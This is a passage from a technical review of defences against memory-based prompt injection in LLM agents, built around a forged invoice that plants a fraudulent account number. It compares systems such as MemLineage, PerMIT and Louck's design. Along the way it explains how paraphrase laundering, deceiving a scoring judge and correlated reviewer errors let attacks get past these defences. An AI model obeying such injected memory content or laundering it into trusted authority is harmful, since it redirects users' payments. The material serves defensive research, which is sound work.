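Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any chain of rewritings in which every link's weight is above the threshold, because each such link passes the label to the next memory. The proof does not show that the weights are right. If no link is above the threshold, MemLineage marks the memory as trusted, so one missed link can move a memory directly from the least trusted label to the most trusted.

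To test this, they used a scripted judge that grew less confident with each rewriting. At rewriting K, the weight was

w = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

With a threshold of 0.30, the note about account X would fare as follows.

| Rewriting | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | stays untrusted |
| 2 | 0.63 | stays untrusted |
| 3 | 0.44 | stays untrusted |
| 4 | 0.31 | stays untrusted |
| 5 | 0.22 | becomes trusted |

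After the fifth rewriting, the harness would allow a payment to account X. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would cause this failure sooner, after the third rewriting, and lowering it to 0.10 would delay it until after the eighth. If the weights keep shrinking at this rate, any threshold above zero eventually fails.

The decay is assumed, not measured from a real judge. It may well be too pessimistic, because each note could closely paraphrase the one before, and a good judge would then score every link highly. But an attacker could also lower a weight, for example by deceiving the judge. In another scripted test with a threshold of 0.30, an attack whose link had a weight of 0.20 succeeded, while one with a weight of 0.50 failed.

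A source with a low weight can still be harmful. An invoice might contribute one line to a long note but determine the entire account number.

Operators can make MemLineage stricter by counting every link with a weight above zero, or by refusing risky actions based on memories with no recorded source. In the tests, the second option blocked one of the four legitimate tasks, a task in which the agent acted on an instruction the user had stored directly.

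MemLineage stopped all three kinds of scripted attack in its main tests. These tests gave every item in the context a weight of 1, which amounts to labelling by the whole context. The results therefore support keeping labels between sessions, but not estimating influence.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses an influence estimate more cautiously. Its method identifies the messages that influenced a response, then has the model rewrite the response from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. The paper compares two versions of this method with asking the model to predict the label. The method gave a more permissive label in over 85% of cases, and Costa and colleagues report that the rewritten responses were about as useful as the originals.

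Writing the response again changes the effect of a wrong estimate. Suppose the analysis overlooks the invoice's influence on the note about account X. The model then writes the note without the invoice and has nowhere to get account X from, so the note is less useful but its label is right. In MemLineage, the same mistake would leave account X in the note and mark it as trusted. A small vulnerability remains, because an outside message could influence which other messages the analysis selects.

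*GIF* (2026) instead measures influence inside the model, by slightly changing the numerical representation of an input passage and recording how much the output probabilities shift. This replaces a judge's opinion with a measurement, but someone still has to decide how much influence to allow.

### Louck's three results

Louck approaches the problem from the attacker's side, by asking which of the signals behind a label an attacker can change. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence D gives to a stored item x, and let t be one or more laundering steps, such as having the agent summarise the item or having a trusted tool repeat it. The defence is malleable if, for some x and t,

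D(t(x)) > D(x),

so that laundering raises the item's authority without anyone's approval. Louck derives three results from this definition:

1. A defence is malleable, and allows a forbidden action, if it relies on an item's content or on a derivation link that laundering can break. The counterexample has three steps: the agent stores an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on it.
2. Recording an item's origin when the agent writes it is necessary. Without that record, a forbidden action is possible.
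3. Authority bound to that origin is sufficient, provided that it survives every rewriting and that only independent confirmation or the user's approval can raise it.

These are proofs about a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two independent confirmations. A program checked every state the model could reach, which was 3,270 states for the third result. Louck also had the program check that no single step can break the security property, and argued by hand that this holds for any number of items and sessions.

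All three results assume that the harness labels each channel correctly. The label depends on how the data arrived, for example through the user's prompt or an authenticated tool, and never on its content. Louck's design treats a tool's output as untrusted if the agent passed the tool anything untrusted. But if an approved accounting tool collected outside invoices on its own, the forged invoice could arrive with the tool's authority.

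Even with the third result, the harness still has to identify a note's sources by context, claim or influence, because the note inherits their origin. Louck adds a test for choosing between these methods, which is whether an attacker can break the record. A harness's own list of everything in the context survives any paraphrase, while a judge's estimate may not. Louck acknowledges that matching values by their text can also fail, for instance if the model assembles an account number from fragments in several messages. ClawMMU would refuse a payment to that account, because it gives the lowest authority to a value it can't trace.

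### How fair is the comparison of defences?

Louck tested five kinds of defence with eight models. The table gives the share of actions that went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Legitimate, confirmed by trusted sources | Legitimate, unconfirmed, without asking the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
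| Labels within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column shows the drawback of Louck's design. A genuine change of bank that appears only in an invoice would have to wait for the user's approval.

Louck represented the rival systems with short rules instead of running them, and those rules determine much of the outcome. The rule for CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as trusted, so its results must match those of having no defence. The rule reflects how both systems track labels within a single session, but a harness that stored their labels with the notes should do considerably better.

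The rule for MemLineage treats an item as trusted whenever it finds no link to an outside source, and the test assumes that a paraphrase removes the link. MemLineage does behave this way if its judge misses the source's influence. But with the setting used in MemLineage's own main tests, every item in the context keeps its full weight, so a paraphrase would not remove the link.

Louck also tried a stricter rule that blocks any action when the link is missing. The success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries fell from 78% to zero, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded, and the rule blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. The comparison is good evidence that a missing record should not count as trust, though it is weak evidence about how MemLineage, CaMeL or FIDES would perform in practice.

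A smaller test with real software is more persuasive. Louck connected the design to Mem0, the memory product that Piet and colleagues also tested. Without a defence, the agents carried out the attack in half of 96 trials. When origins were recorded outside Mem0's text, the agents never carried it out, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions still went ahead, the same as without the defence. The test used only two attack scenarios, but it shows that labels can survive consolidation in a real product.

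### Biased answers and permitted values

These systems focus on consequential tool calls, so the agent's answers are largely unprotected. If the user asks whether a supplier is reliable, an outside email praising the supplier may influence the reply. A user who trusts that reply might then pay the supplier personally, and no check on the agent's tools would apply. Louck found that this kind of bias in answers remained high under every defence tested, and suggests showing the source alongside the answer.

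A bad choice among permitted values can also get through. Account B belongs to an approved supplier, and its number comes from the user's own message, so ClawMMU could let the agent pay the wrong supplier. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still pass a wrong value that has enough authority. A stricter policy could block this payment by tying each account to one supplier, but somebody would have to write such a rule for every choice that matters, including when to pay. An email that calls an invoice urgent could still lead the agent to pay the right supplier, at the right account, a month before the user meant to.

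## Who may raise a note's authority?

ClawMMU and Louck's design both hold back a risky payment until somebody approves it. The least-trusted-input rule needs such a step because taking the minimum can only lower labels, and an agent whose notes had all fallen to the external level could not use any of them to make a payment. The rule must therefore include endorsement, which deliberately raises a label. The hard part is deciding who may endorse a note and how much one endorsement should permit.

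### When is an endorsement safe?

A password checker has to let a stranger's guess affect the trusted decision of whether to log them in. A rule that untrusted data may never influence trusted data would prevent anyone from logging in. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, use this example to argue that the rule is too strict for most real systems. But a system that allows exceptions loses the rule's guarantee, so the theory of endorsement is about limiting how an attacker can exploit those exceptions.

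Much of that theory began with the opposite problem, releasing secrets. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, discuss a program that publishes a secret z if a variable x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program publishes anything, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls what it publishes. They call the release robust if the attacker controls neither, so that interfering with the program reveals no more than watching it.

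This is stricter than controlling who may order the release, because an attacker who can't give the order may still influence whoever does. The same is true of approving a note. The fraudster can't press the user's "approve" button, but can write an invoice that persuades the user to press it. A safe endorsement therefore has to meet two conditions:

- Untrusted data may not influence the decision to trust it.
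- Only a party entitled to vouch for the data may make that decision.

Cecchetti and colleagues enforce the first condition by letting a program endorse data only at a point the program reached without relying on anything untrusted. Read strictly, this rules out a program that endorses account X if the number seems plausible, because the number would have influenced the decision. The evidence must come from a source the fraudster doesn't control, such as a phone call to the real supplier.

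*Decentralized Robustness*, by Chong and Myers, deals with the second condition among parties who don't trust each other. One party can delegate its authority to another, who then "acts for" it. A statement about who influenced some data counts for the user only if whoever made it acts for the user. If the user has delegated authority to an accountant, the accountant can therefore vouch for account X, but the fraudster cannot. Delegation is also transitive, so if the accountant delegates to an AI agent, the agent acts for the user too.

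Cecchetti and colleagues add a further condition, transparent endorsement, which requires that the party that supplied the data must have been able to read it. (Louck uses the term more loosely, to mean that only a trusted party may endorse.) In their example, a badly labelled password checker lets malicious code submit the stored password as the guess, so an attacker can log in without knowing it. An agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the user's firm accepts a change of bank only from someone who can quote a customer number. A fraudster who doesn't know the number could still pass the check if the agent copied it from the firm's records into the request.

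An agent asked to approve its own note about account X fails both main conditions. The invoice shaped the note and may also shape the agent's answer, and the decision about where the money goes belongs to the user. The user could delegate that decision to the agent, but that would satisfy only the second condition. A fresh copy of the model would not have read the invoice, but it would still have to read the note to judge it.

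### PerMIT's confirmation gate

The most direct alternative is to ask the user. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, present a memory system that trusts only what the user types and what the user confirms at a gate. Like CaMeL and FIDES, it separates the planning model from a reading model. The planning model sees untrusted memory only as opaque handles, which are references that reveal nothing about their contents. The forged invoice would go through PerMIT like this:

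1. The agent fetches the invoice. The harness stores it as untrusted and tells the planning model only that the call is finished.
2. The planning model asks for a summary. The reading model writes one that includes account X, and the planning model gets a handle to it. The summary is still untrusted.
3. Weeks later, the user types "pay the supplier". The planning model asks for the supplier's account number and gets another handle.
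4. The planning model passes this handle to the payment tool, which triggers the gate. The user sees account X, where it came from and the original request.
5. If the user rejects the number, no payment takes place. If the user accepts it, the harness makes the payment and stores a new, confirmed copy of the number for use with the payment tool. The original stays untrusted.

A search returns a handle even when it finds nothing, so the planning model can't tell whether the search found a note. The model can write its own notes and read them back, but it can never use them to authorise a sensitive action such as a payment.

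Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design and checked both with the proof assistant Lean. The first, Action Integrity, guarantees that for every value that reaches a sensitive tool, the user either typed exactly that value or accepted exactly that value for that tool. This holds regardless of what the planning model does or what the attacker writes.

The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs in which the user types the same things and the model makes the same random choices, but the untrusted content differs. Let D be everything the gate displays, together with the decisions made there, and B the planning model's behaviour. Then

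D(run 1) = D(run 2) ⟹ B(run 1) = B(run 2).

Untrusted memory can therefore change the agent's behaviour only by changing what appears at the gate or what somebody decides there. This restriction covers more than tracking the account number would, because it also applies to the choice of tool and to when a payment happens relative to the agent's other steps. The displayed content can still do harm, because a user who confirms a misleading note lets it influence the agent's plans.

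The theorems describe a model of the harness, and real code may depart from that model. Jiang and colleagues found such a gap in the published code for the strictest *Trojan Hippo* defence, which is supposed to block all outgoing email once the assistant has read the inbox. With GLM-5, 10% of attacks still succeeded for two kinds of memory. The email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the check on outgoing email read a different one.

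### Can a model do the confirming?

A user could let a model run the gate. Jiang and colleagues tested this with the *Trojan Hippo* email attacks. They compared a gate that accepts everything with gates run by a simulated user who is always right, the agent's own model and two small Qwen models. Each cell gives average task success, then attack success.

| Who decides | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
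|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, search over past conversations | 86%; 0% | 73%; 10% | 68%; 80% | 99%; 20% |
| Accepts everything | 97%; 0% | 93%; 10% | 91%; 10% | 89%; 0% |
| Always right | 97%; 0% | 93%; 0% | 91%; 0% | 89%; 0% |
| Agent's own model | 93%; 0% | 88%; 0% | 91%; 0% | 83%; 0% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | 87%; 0% | 83%; 0% | 78%; 0% | 79%; 0% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 83%; 0% | 84%; 0% | 71%; 0% | 84%; 0% |

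The zeros are less impressive than they look, because even the gate that accepted everything let through no more than 10% of attacks. The reading model sometimes returned clean text or refused to pass on the attack, so the verifiers had little left to stop. Nobody tuned the attacks to deceive the verifiers, either. The results are good evidence for keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, but weak evidence that a model can replace the user at the gate.

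Verifiers also wrongly reject legitimate requests. The agent's own model rejected 9% to 14% of them, depending on the model. The smaller Qwen verifier rejected 17% to 26% and the larger one 8% to 32%, so the larger verifier was not reliably better.

A verifier that checked the forged invoice by reading only the text would face the limit that Fei and colleagues proved for text-only systems. A verifier that could consult the firm's supplier file would do better, but the evidence would then come from the file. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Action Integrity assumes that whoever accepts a value does so correctly, and that a model may accept one wrongly.

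### How much should one approval cover?

A PerMIT confirmation covers an exact value and a named tool, but not the task, the purpose, the time or the other values in the call. Suppose the user approved account B last year for a one-off payment to a contractor. If the agent now recalls B and mistakes it for the supplier's account, the payment goes through without another confirmation. The amount can also be wrong, because the user may have approved it for a different payment.

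Confirmations don't expire either. If the user confirms account X and later learns that the invoice was a forgery, the agent can keep paying X until somebody deletes the confirmed copy. Jiang and colleagues mention time-limited approvals as a possible extension but haven't included them in their proofs.

Louck ties an approval much more closely to one payment. The approval is a single-use token for a particular tool, account and amount, with a timestamp and a unique number. Changing the account or amount after the user approves invalidates the token, which closes the check-to-use gap that Unix programs had. A reused token also fails. But a monthly payment to an account known only from an invoice could need twelve approvals a year, whereas PerMIT would need one.

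The system built by Xu and colleagues allows a compromise. It records who approved an action, the action's target and its level of risk. The approval can also include an expiry date or an amount limit. For example, the user could approve payments of up to $500 to account B until December. The experiments tested only yes-or-no approvals, so they don't show how well people would choose such limits.

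An approval can also cover a whole piece of text. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve each action separately, but if the user endorses the email first, that one approval covers all ten. Prudentia, their version of FIDES, lets the agent choose whether to ask for an endorsement, since some tasks need no consequential action after the agent reads the text.

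| Design | What one approval covers | Later payments to the same account |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | one value in one tool | no further approval |
| Louck | one payment | new approval each time, unless trusted sources confirm the account |
| Xu and colleagues | one target and kind of action, with optional limits | allowed within the limits |
| Kolluri and colleagues | a whole piece of text | allowed while the agent's context stays trusted |

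Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES in the tests with o4-mini, partly because users could endorse whole texts. But a user who endorsed the forged invoice would also endorse account X, perhaps after reading only the line about what was delivered. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing secrets, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. That argument seems just as strong for payment details.

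Their count of approvals covers only tasks that the agent completed without an attacker present, so it measures how often an agent interrupts the user, not how well the user decides. Single-use approvals are probably worth the extra interruptions for payments to new accounts. A reusable approval makes more sense for something like the address of a colleague the user emails every day.

### Two independent sources

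Louck also lets the harness raise a note's authority without asking anyone, if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value. For account X, these could be the firm's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. Three copies of the invoice would not count, because the harness counts only sources it already trusts and can authenticate.

To be independent, the sources must have separate identities and separate owners, and must not get their data from the same place. For example, if a clerk has copied account X from the forged invoice into two of the firm's databases, the databases agree only because both entries came from that invoice.

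This rule satisfies the first condition for endorsement better than the other approaches, because the decision depends on records the fraudster doesn't control rather than on anyone's impression of the invoice. It also improves task success. When Louck removed it, average task success across eight models fell from 96% to 77%, while attack success stayed at zero. Without the rule, the harness blocked legitimate actions that outside information had prompted and trusted sources could have confirmed.

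Louck then tested attacks in which the attacker controls some of the trusted sources. The second-to-last column gives attack success when the harness counts each source separately, and the last column gives it when the harness counts sources in the same administrative domain as one.

| Sources the attacker controls | Sources required | Simple count | Shared domain counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
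| Two, unrelated | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two, unrelated | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Requiring more sources makes fraud harder, but fewer legitimate payments will qualify. A genuine change of bank may qualify only after somebody has updated the register and the bank can confirm the new number. Until then, the agent has to ask the user. Louck didn't measure how often two independent sources exist for everyday actions. A small business's payment to a local supplier may well have only one.

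### A community of users

PerMIT can also pool confirmations from many users. When enough users have accepted the same shared entry for the same tool, the entry becomes "community-confirmed", and others can use it without confirming it themselves. A valid rejection freezes the entry's promotion and sends it to a panel drawn from later users.

In the main setting, promotion takes ten acceptances. Suppose an attacker controls two of the accounts and each honest reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a harmful entry. All eight honest reviewers would have to miss it, and the chance of that is

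0.4⁸ ≈ 0.07%.

The panel could also clear a harmful entry by mistake, which raises the limit to about 0.9% per attempt. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing cut the approvals each user had to give by 38%.

These figures depend on reviewers making largely independent mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that harmful promotions and wrongful removals both became more likely when mistakes were correlated. A fraudster could easily cause correlated mistakes by sending the same forged invoice to every customer of a large supplier, since each customer would see account X beside a familiar name.

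The users may not be entitled to vouch for the account anyway. Under Chong and Myers' approach, confirmations from ten strangers count for a user only if that user has delegated the decision to them. Few people would knowingly let strangers decide where their money goes, though they might trust strangers on how to fix a phone.

Jiang and colleagues tested the sharing of that kind of knowledge. Communities of agents built shared notes on telecom support problems, and none of 12 planted injections became community-confirmed. With notes from 90 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score on new problems rose from 0.65 to 0.80. Unfiltered notes raised it to 0.88, so the approval process may have excluded some useful knowledge. In a separate banking test, where agents could already look up most of what they needed, shared notes did not detectably improve performance.

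### Will the user notice?

One objection to a confirmation gate is that a person shown a plausible account number will approve it. Action Integrity would still hold, because the user accepted that exact number for the payment tool. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a real user into confirming, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much time or care people take when confirming.

Fei and colleagues' limit also applies to people. A user who sees only the invoice's account number, source and supplier name has no more evidence than a model would, and so has little reason to question the number. The gate could help by also showing trusted payment records, for example that the last twelve payments to this supplier went to a different account.

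The best reply to the objection is that a firm can at least audit the decision. Programmers have long argued that they can focus security reviews on the places where a program changes a label. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) give this argument a formal basis in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*. They prove that, for programs that pass their checker, an attacker who can interfere at any point is no more powerful than one who can act only where labels change. The proof covers a small programming language, and Reasoning Integrity gives a comparable guarantee for PerMIT's memory interface, whatever model does the planning.

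If money goes missing, the firm can therefore start with the log of confirmations instead of every email the agent has read. The log would show that somebody accepted account X, what they saw and which request they were answering. The firm could then delete the confirmed account number and change what the gate displays. Louck's version links the log's entries cryptographically, so any later change to one would be detectable. The log is also more useful when each approval covers only one payment. Under PerMIT, every payment to account X after the first would rely on the original decision, with no sign in the log that anyone had reconsidered it.
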